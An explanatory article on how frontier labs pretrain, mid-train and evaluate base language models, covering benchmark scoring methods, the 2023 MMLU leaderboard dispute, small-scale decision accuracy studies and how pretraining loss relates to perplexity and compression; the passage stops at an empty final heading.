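# Pretrained base models in frontier AI development: what their test results show and what they leave out

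## What is a base model, and what happens to it before release?

A base model is a large language model that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Chatbots and AI agents start out as base models, but the public rarely sees these early versions. Developers test them closely, and some of the results became public in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released internal measurements of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded in December with Anthropic's own measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both asked whether such measurements could help set limits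 on AI development.

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably treat a question as a request. If it is given "What is the capital of Australia?", a likely continuation is "What is the capital of New Zealand?" and more questions like it, because on the web that sentence often appears in quizzes and worksheets. A finished assistant replies that it is Canberra. The base model has also learned this fact, and will very probably supply the right word if given "The capital of Australia is". Later training, called post-training, makes the model treat questions as requests much more reliably, and Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, credits it with making ChatGPT such an improvement on GPT-3.

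### Data, tokenizer and pretraining

Developers start by collecting text. Trinity Large, which the American company Arcee AI released in early 2026, is one of the better documented cases. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 20 trillion tokens, of which 17 trillion were used in training. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of one. The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the collection, mostly by having language models rephrase good web pages. For example, a model might rewrite an article as questions and answers or in the tone of a lesson.

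MAI-Base-1 is the base model for Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the company pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens with no synthetic text, and tried to filter AI-written pages out of the web data. Code makes up 55% of the pretraining mix and general web text only 15%.

Developers also have to choose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before pretraining begins. Trinity's has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. It splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, because earlier research found that this helps with arithmetic. Sirovatka and colleagues built it before their multilingual data was ready, which they say is why it cuts Chinese, Japanese and Korean into more tokens than DeepSeek's tokenizer does.

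Pretraining repeats one operation many times. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. The average penalty for these predictions is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. For Trinity Large, each update used about 100 million tokens at first and about 134 million later. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's blog post on the release, the run took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips.

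Developers usually quote two sizes for a "mixture of experts" model like Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total, of which only 13 billion are active for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, and a router picks four of them for each token, alongside one that is always on. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token takes. K2-V2, a model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (no relation to the Chinese model Kimi K2), has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, pretraining K2-V2 on about 12 trillion tokens took roughly 5 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24, roughly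 a quarter as many, even though it has nearly six times as many parameters.

### Mid-training and the blurred boundary

Towards the end of pretraining, developers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They also shift the training data from general web pages towards code, mathematics, science and long documents. This phase is called mid-training. At Arcee, it was the second and third of three data phases. The technical report gives the phases' proportions as 13:4:3, while the blog post gives 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, so mid-training used 6 or 7 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens. A further stage then trained the model to handle inputs of about 256,000 tokens, up from about 8,000.

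The data for that last stage included what Sirovatka and colleagues call instruction-style data, which they added to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Base*, describes the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as coming before any instruction tuning. Both statements can be true because instruction tuning is a separate stage of training. The base model had not been through that stage, but it had already been trained on many instructions with their answers.

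"Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in," Arcee wrote in its blog post, and it released a second checkpoint, TrueBase, for researchers who want a model without any. TrueBase comes from the same training run at 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate came down. It was probably still trained on a good deal of question-and-answer text, though that text may not count as instruction data. Some of the rephrased web text took the form of questions and answers, and the technical report describes all three phases as drawing on the same sources in different proportions.

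*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) shows how much a model can improve in mid-training, before any post-training. The team ran four mid-training stages totalling about 2.7 trillion tokens. They collected over 250 million mathematics problems and had two finished reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions with their working. They also generated demonstrations of more than 100 styles of reasoning. Before mid-training, the model solved none of the problems on AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved over 80% of them at least once in 64 attempts, and with a prompt that encouraged reasoning it got nearly half right on a single attempt. Two older base models of similar size, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, did poorly even with 64 attempts, and the team believes neither had seen reasoning data in mid-training.

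Memorised questions don't seem to explain the jump. When the team prompted each model with the opening sentences of AIME 2025 problems, K2-V2 reproduced the next sentence word for word 14% of the time, against 23% for Qwen2.5 72B. A better explanation is that K2-V2 was trained on solutions from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, so it got part of its post-training indirectly. The team also noticed that some scores rose sharply at the very start of a training stage and then stayed flat, which they interpreted as a change in output style rather than new knowledge.

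The three models in the table are all "base models", and they had very different preparation.

| | Trinity Large Base | MAI-Base-1 | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 400B / 13B | 1T / 35B | 70B / 70B |
| Pretraining tokens | 17T, including mid-training | 30T | about 12T |
| Mid-training tokens | 6–7T of the 17T | 3.55T | about 2.7T |
| AI-written text | over 8T tokens generated for the mix | none, by policy | some in pretraining, more in mid-training |
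| Instructions or worked reasoning | instruction-style data in the long-input stage | no reasoning traces | solutions to over 250M maths problems |

A high mathematics score for a base model may reflect strong pretraining, or it may mean that the developer did some of the later training early. It is hard to tell which without knowing what went into mid-training.

### From base model to product

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns to produce similar responses. Arcee used public instruction data, human-written prompts, and instructions generated by stronger models. It also used recordings of coding sessions, including edits, tool calls and test results, so that the model would learn the whole cycle of editing, running and testing code.

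Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. Arcee scored attempts with automatic checks where a task had a clear right answer and with a second model's judgement where it did not. Its reinforcement learning stage was short, while Microsoft's ran for thousands of steps and produced three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft then combined them into a single model. Microsoft AI says the base model needs this further training because pretraining and mid-training supply knowledge and predictive skill but do not determine how the model should behave, how it should work through long tasks, or how much computation it should spend on an answer.

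The scores for Trinity Large give a rough idea of the effect of post-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model got 44% and the lightly post-trained Preview version got 63%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap was smaller, with scores of 83% and 87%. Training may not account for all of the difference, because the base model saw five solved examples before each question in both tests, and Sirovatka and colleagues do not report how Preview was prompted.

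Developers test a model's safety before release. This includes red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Microsoft used both internal and independent red teams and ran red-teaming throughout development, so the stages are not strictly sequential.

Users receive the model plus a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and sets limits on its work. Arcee trained Preview to operate inside several existing coding harnesses. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki similarly holds that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. K2-V2 does not fit Raschka's division neatly,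 because its "knowledge" stage included a large amount of worked reasoning.

### One base model, several releases

Post-training a model costs less than pretraining a new one, so developers often build several products on one base. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a later reasoning version, lists four checkpoints in the family: TrueBase, Base, Preview and Thinking. Someone who knew of only Preview and Thinking could easily mistake them for two generations of model, although they share a base.

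Outsiders have to infer whether closed models share a base model. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists pretraining losses of about 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.904 for o1 and 0.902 for o3. On Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the same three models score 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The obvious explanation is that the models in each group share a base model or have very similar ones.

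That is likely but not proven, because separate pretraining runs can end at similar losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with steady gains resuming only at GPT-5.3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both in that flat stretch but use different tokenizers, so they almost certainly come from different runs. Mowshowitz notes that the change of tokenizer may also distort the comparison. Still, a new version number is weak evidence of a new base model. Some of OpenAI's largest jumps in capability came with almost no change in pretraining loss.

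Anyone can examine a base model if its developer publishes the weights, meaning the trained parameters. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi K2), Arcee and the K2 Team publish their base weights, as Google does for its smaller Gemma models, and Meta and Alibaba did for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the base weights of their current GPT and Claude models private, as Google does with Gemini. Microsoft AI tested MAI-Base-1 against base models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Google because most commercial interfaces do not allow that kind of measurement. Checkpoints from before mid-training are rare, but VentureBeat exaggerated when it described nearly every open release other than TrueBase as already altered by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, given the base models listed above.

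### Why the end of pretraining matters to a lab

By the end of pretraining, a lab has typically used most of the computing that will go into a model, but it cannot yet sell the result as an assistant. Arcee AI says the whole Trinity effort cost $20 million, including salaries and data, and produced four models in six months. Most of the computing went into pretraining, which left so little time on the cluster afterwards that Sirovatka and colleagues call Preview a preliminary release. Pretraining's share is probably lower at labs that do more post-training, and Arcee says its competitors' reinforcement learning runs last for months.

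The lab then has to choose between paying for post-training, pretraining for longer, and giving up on the model. Arcee faced a version of this choice early, when its first attempts at Trinity Large went wrong. The loss fell normally for a while, but then the router began sending tokens to the sub-networks more and more unevenly, some sub-networks collapsed, and progress stalled. The team made six changes at once and the next run was stable, but they had no time to find out which change had worked. A fault that appears at the end of a run costs far more, and so does a model that turns out weaker than hoped. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

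## How do labs test a model that has only been pretrained?

To make that choice, a lab has to measure what the base model can do, and chatting with it doesn't work well. Given a quiz instruction such as "Reply with one letter", it may produce another instruction or a forum comment about the quiz. If the model scores badly, the lab can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or continued the prompt as if it were a different kind of document.

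Small formatting details also affect scores. MATH, a set of competition problems, accepts an answer only inside a particular typesetting command, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, mixes Windows and Unix line endings. Microsoft AI found that how a base model handles such details depends on the formats in its training data. A new data source can therefore change a score without making the model better at mathematics or programming. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post from a small lab that builds coding models, calls tests based on sampled text unreliable for base models for the same reason.

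### Few-shot prompting

Labs usually write the prompt so that the right kind of answer is its natural continuation. They put several solved examples before the real question, all in the same layout, and end the prompt at the last "Answer:". This is called few-shot prompting, and a "5-shot" score comes from prompts with five examples. The examples don't change the model's parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper popularized the practice in 2020.

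The choice of examples affects the score. If the answer to four of the five examples is A, the model becomes more likely to answer A. In *OLMES*, a testing standard from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that different groups tested the same benchmark with no examples, five or 25, often picked at random. The standard uses a fixed set of examples for each benchmark, with the correct letters evenly spread. Each set has five examples because adding more rarely changes the score much.

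### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice tests suit base models because the model doesn't have to write anything. Instead, the tester looks at the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. In text scoring, also called the cloze method, the prompt contains the question without the options. The tester puts each option after "Answer:" in turn and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of the whole answer.

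Gu and colleagues use a school science question about which material makes up most of Earth's core. The probabilities below are invented, but a small model early in training could produce similar ones.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | **0.30** | 0.01 |
| B. iron | 0.24 | **0.22** |
| C. magma | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| D. quartz | 0.18 | 0.002 |

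The model gets the question wrong under letter scoring, where it picks basalt, but right under text scoring, where it picks iron. It has learned to associate Earth's core with iron but not to express that answer as a letter, so its letter probabilities are nearly even, with a slight lean towards A.

Gu and colleagues observed this stage in checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424, an Ai2 model. Its letter scores on MMLU were no better than chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, while its text scores were already improving. Later the text scores levelled off and the letter scores overtook them. Strong models can score much higher with letters than with text. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with text on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Text scoring doesn't let the model compare the options, and it can't deal sensibly with "none of the above".

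Text scoring also favours short answers, since each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Suppose the right answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a wrong answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. The totals are about 0.001 and 0.008, so the wrong answer wins. Testers correct for this by taking the logarithm and dividing by length:

score = ln P(answer | question) / number of tokens in the answer

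The scores are now −0.69 and −1.61, and the right answer wins. Some testers divide by characters instead. Another correction compares the answer's probability with and without the question:

score = ln [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:") ]

This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". Gu and colleagues tried four variants on 15 models and found that the best one depended on the benchmark.

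### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company that ran the ranking, investigated by testing the same models with three different programs. All three used the same MMLU questions and five examples per prompt.

The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token. Stanford's program, HELM, took the model's most likely next token and gave a point only if it was the right letter. The Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the resulting scores, including these:

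| Model | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The first two programs can disagree. If a model's most likely next word is "Zygote" but it ranks the right letter above the other three, the original program marks the answer correct and HELM marks it wrong. They nearly agreed on LLaMA 65B, presumably because five examples were enough to keep it answering in letters. The Harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower, behind Falcon-40B, while the much weaker GPT-NeoX-20B gained seven points. The prompts also differed slightly (the Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices"), so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. Volunteers then rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to match the original.

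That fixed one benchmark, but in 2024 Gu and colleagues found two different published "25-shot" scores for Llama 3 8B on another, ARC-Challenge: 60.2% on the leaderboard and 78.6% on Meta's model card. The leaderboard had scored the text of each answer option, while Meta had scored the option letters. Llama 3 8B did about as well as the older Llama 2 13B by the leaderboard's method, and 11 points better than it by Meta's.

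OLMES specifies the exact prompts, the five examples, the length correction and the sample of questions for ten benchmarks. It also has testers score each model in two ways, by the letter it chooses and by the probability it assigns to the text of each answer, and keep the better result. This lets one table include small models that can't yet answer by letter and large ones that can, but two numbers in the same column may come from different tests. The 2024 version covers only multiple-choice questions.

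Ai2 uses the OLMES standard in its own research, but many developers still don't follow any standard. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for publishing too little about their prompts for outsiders to repeat the tests. Sirovatka and colleagues list a zero-shot ARC-Challenge score of 65% for Trinity Large Base without naming the scoring rule. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller and older model, gets 79% under OLMES. Trinity is very unlikely to be worse at school science, so its 65% is probably a text score and should be compared with Llama 3 70B's text score of 69%.

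### Generated answers and repeated attempts

For mathematics and programming, testers usually have the model write a solution. They stop it once it finishes the answer, because a base model will often go on to invent the next question, and then check the result automatically. A program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases. When an answer can be worded in many ways, a second model judges it. Microsoft AI notes that this kind of testing is slow and expensive during pretraining, because labs optimise their training software for processing text rather than generating it.

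A base model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore often sample several attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. OpenAI researchers published the standard way to estimate it in 2021, along with the programming benchmark HumanEval. If the model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

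where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With ten attempts and two correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tester averages this over all the problems. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 67% in this example and is too low on average.

Pass@k is useful for base models because a solution that turns up once in 64 attempts gives reinforcement learning something to reward. A high score means little when random guesses often succeed. On four-option questions, random guessing gets 99% at pass@16. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would succeed only about 6% of the time. Random guessing therefore can't explain K2-V2's AIME score of over 80% at pass@64.

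### Tests before and during a run

A lab can't afford to train its largest model several times to find the best recipe, so it compares recipes on smaller models first. Microsoft AI uses what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models of the same design with between 365 million and about 36 billion active parameters. It checks whether a change still helps as the models get bigger, because many improvements fade with scale. To compare recipes, it combines nearly 40 measurements of loss on held-out text into one score. Code counts for half of the score, mathematics for 17.5%, other technical subjects for another 17.5%, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%.

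Magic trains three models for each proposed change, with the largest using 100 times as much compute as the smallest. It keeps the change if a curve fitted to the three results suggests it will help at full scale. Every few weeks it also trains a model at a tenth of full scale.

These forecasts can fail. Microsoft AI compared two data mixes, one heavy in code and one heavy in science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mix did better on held-out science text. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led on science text at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through training and finished ahead. Microsoft AI's best explanation is that two of the science sources were good but repetitive. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other, and the larger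 models had probably learned all they could from them.

In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team compared ways of lowering the learning rate on a pilot model with 257 million parameters. Lowering it all the way to zero gave the best loss. But in the main run, progress stalled once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team changed the plan and held the rate at that level.

Labs also test checkpoints during training. When Sirovatka and colleagues extended the Trinity models to longer inputs, they used a test that hides several labelled facts in a long text and asks for one of them. On inputs of about 128,000 tokens, the smallest model, Trinity Nano, scored 0.38 after training at that length and 0.55 after training at twice that length. Changes to the data and settings raised its score to 0.86. Trinity Large scored 0.99 at 256,000 tokens, the longest inputs it had trained on, 0.98 at twice that length,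 and 0.42 at a million tokens. The test is quick and gives a clear signal, but finding a planted fact is much easier than understanding a long document.

Some labs also try a little post-training on the base model. Magic runs a short round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting directly from the base model, and the K2 Team briefly fine-tuned its base model to show what it could do. This comes closer to measuring what the lab cares about, but Microsoft AI considers full post-training far too expensive to repeat for every candidate data mix.

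### Which benchmarks work on small models?

Small-scale tests are only useful if the recipe that does best at small scale also does best at large scale. Two Ai2 studies from 2025 measured how often that happens. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which made 1,050 models, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better 1-billion-parameter models. They called the share of pairs where this held decision accuracy. Random guessing would score 50%.

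Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which collection would produce the better large model about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results from several model sizes, and none predicted better for the same compute. Accuracy varied widely by benchmark. Tiny models were enough to rank the collections on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, even fairly large ones did little better than chance.

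Small models almost never write a working program, so they all score close to zero on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. But they differ in how much probability they assign to a correct program, and ranking them by that probability instead of by score raised decision accuracy on both benchmarks from around chance to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked why some benchmarks work better than others. They defined two quantities:

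signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints / average of those scores

This noise can be substantial. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, the ARC-Challenge score varied within a 1.7-percentage-point range. If two recipes' scores differ by less than that, which one wins may depend on exactly when training stopped.

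The study covered 30 benchmarks and several hundred models (375 in the abstract, 465 in the introduction). The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. Heineman and colleagues then replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, a form of loss, measured on the correct answers. The table shows how this changed the ratio and how well results from models with 150 million parameters then predicted the ranking of models with 1 billion.

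| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |

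The mathematics rows look better than they are because this study ranks both small and large models by the probability they assign to correct solutions. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that small models can predict which large model will assign a higher probability to correct solutions. That model may not be the one that solves more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models could predict which large model would solve more problems on two mathematics benchmarks, and found the predictions close to chance.

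Heineman and colleagues also found improvements that take fewer resources. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 of the 57 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, so a longer test isn't always better. Bad questions may explain some of the low ratios. Earlier research had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

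The two studies share authors, and the second reuses the first one's models, so they are not independent. Both also test rankings only up to 1 billion parameters, well below the scale at which the ranking of Microsoft AI's two data mixes reversed.

### Reading a table of results

Developers who publish base-model results usually put them in one dense table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a September 2026 paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, uses such a table to compare the new base model with two predecessors, all tested with the same in-house software. In the table, "exact match" means the model's answer must match the reference answer.

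| Benchmark | Task | Examples and scoring | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | University entrance and professional exams | 3–5, exact match | 83.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder MMLU with up to ten options | 5, exact match | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| C-Eval | Chinese-language exams | 5, exact match | 92.1 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| MultiLoKo | Local knowledge in many languages | 5, judged by a model | 42.6 | 50.9 | 45.5 |
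| SimpleQA Verified | Obscure facts, short answers | 25, exact match | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions across many fields | 5, exact match | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles that older models failed | 3, exact match | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| BBEH | Harder replacements for BBH | 1, exact match | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.2 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a passage | 1, word overlap | 88.6 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
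| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest next event | 0, exact match | 85.7 | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Programs that use many code libraries | 3, pass@1 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 0, pass@1 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 8, exact match | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4, exact match | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | GSM8K problems in other languages | 8, exact match | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
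| LongBench-V2 | Questions about long documents | 1, exact match | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions with images | 4, exact match | – | – | 56.5 |
| CVBench | Counting and positions in images | 4, exact match | – | – | 77.9 |
| DocVQA | Questions about scanned documents | 4, judged by a model | – | – | 95.6 |
| RefCOCO | Locating a described object in a picture | 0, overlap with the right area | – | – | 86.0 |

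The number of examples in the prompt depends on the task. HellaSwag and HumanEval need none, because an unfinished story or function is already text for the model to continue. SimpleQA Verified uses 25, probably to show the model that the answer should be only a name or a date.

V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, V4.1 Flash has 552 billion (plus another 196 billion in a look-up memory) and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Their scores on SimpleQA Verified rise in the same order, from 30 to 42 to 55, as one would expect if recalling obscure facts depends mainly on how much a model can store. On GSM8K all three score above 90, which leaves little room for a better model to score much higher.

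V4.1 Flash has the best score on GSM8K but the worst on MGSM, which contains the same kind of problem in other languages, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain the low score. A general decline in other languages is also an unlikely explanation, because the model scored higher than V4 Flash on MultiLoKo. Something about the format of the translated problems may be the cause.

DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties, which is too strict for some benchmarks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.6 points, and V4.1 Flash's lead over V4 Pro comes to about four problems. DeepSeek also describes V4.1 Flash as fully on par with its predecessors. That is generous, because V4 Pro is ahead on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks, including by 13 points on SimpleQA Verified and six on LongBench-V2. The efficiency claim is stronger, since V4.1 Flash comes close on most of the other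 benchmarks while using 8 billion active parameters to read a prompt and 16 billion to write, compared with V4 Pro's 49 billion.

DeepSeek also measured bits per byte on held-out internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1 Flash did best on every set, ahead of even V4 Pro, which beats it on most of the benchmarks.

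## What does pretraining loss measure, and when can two models' losses be compared?

Three common ways to report a model's pretraining loss are bits per byte, the average penalty per token, and perplexity. All three are calculated from the same probabilities, but they can rank two models differently, and labs don't all report the same one.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

To measure loss, a tester runs the model over text that the lab kept out of training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss is the average penalty:

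loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(1), p(2) and so on are the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives them these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Penalty (−ln p) | Penalty in bits (−log₂ p) |
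|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| really | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| Total | | 10.1 | 14.6 |

The loss is 10.1 divided by four, or 2.53. Researchers also call this the cross-entropy. Perplexity is its exponential:

perplexity = e^loss

The perplexity in the example is 12.6, which means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 12.6 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the label on OpenAI's chart, is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

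An untrained model that gives every token in a 200,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of 12.2. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5. The loss is this low partly because of the test text, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes as a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's own codebase. Code is repetitive and has strict rules, so much of it is easy to predict.

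Bits per byte takes the same total penalty and divides it by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. A byte is a unit of computer storage. An ordinary English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion, which also changes natural logarithms into bits:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

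"I really like chocolate" has 23 bytes, counting the spaces, so the model's 14.6 bits come to 0.635 bits per byte.

### Prediction and compression

If someone uses the model to compress the sentence, the file is also roughly 14.6 bits long. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes the method, arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s. The program starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "I" gets a stretch 0.1 wide. The program then divides that stretch among the possible second tokens, and "really" gets 2% of it, which leaves a stretch 0.002 wide. After all four tokens, the stretch is 0.00004 wide.

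Any number inside that stretch identifies the sentence, and writing one down precisely enough takes about −log₂ 0.00004 = 14.6 bits, plus a bit or two for rounding. Uncompressed, the sentence takes 184 bits. A recipient with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. Better predictions leave a wider stretch, which takes fewer bits to identify. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and Kaplan defines loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text.

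The file size doesn't include the model. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) points out that a full description of the data includes both the compressed text and the model needed to unpack it. The paper also cites earlier findings that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, compresses text much better than ordinary programs such as gzip. But at two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. A model that large can store many passages word for word and "compress" them to almost nothing, so the test has to use text the model hasn't seen.

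### Why loss falls smoothly when scores jump

Suppose a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. For simplicity, assume the model gives each correct token the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
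| 0.98 | 0.02 | 82% |

The first improvement lowers the loss the most but barely changes the score. The second is smaller but raises the score from 3% to 35%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had suddenly gained a new ability. Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, since the score for a question changes only when the right option overtakes the highest-ranked wrong one. Magic prefers loss for base models partly because it shows progress before models reach such thresholds.

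The average can also hide a mistake that matters. Suppose a model predicts a 1,000-token proof almost perfectly but gives a probability of only 0.01 to the one digit the answer depends on. That digit adds less than 0.005 to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a common type of model. If the model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity.

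### Models with different tokenizers

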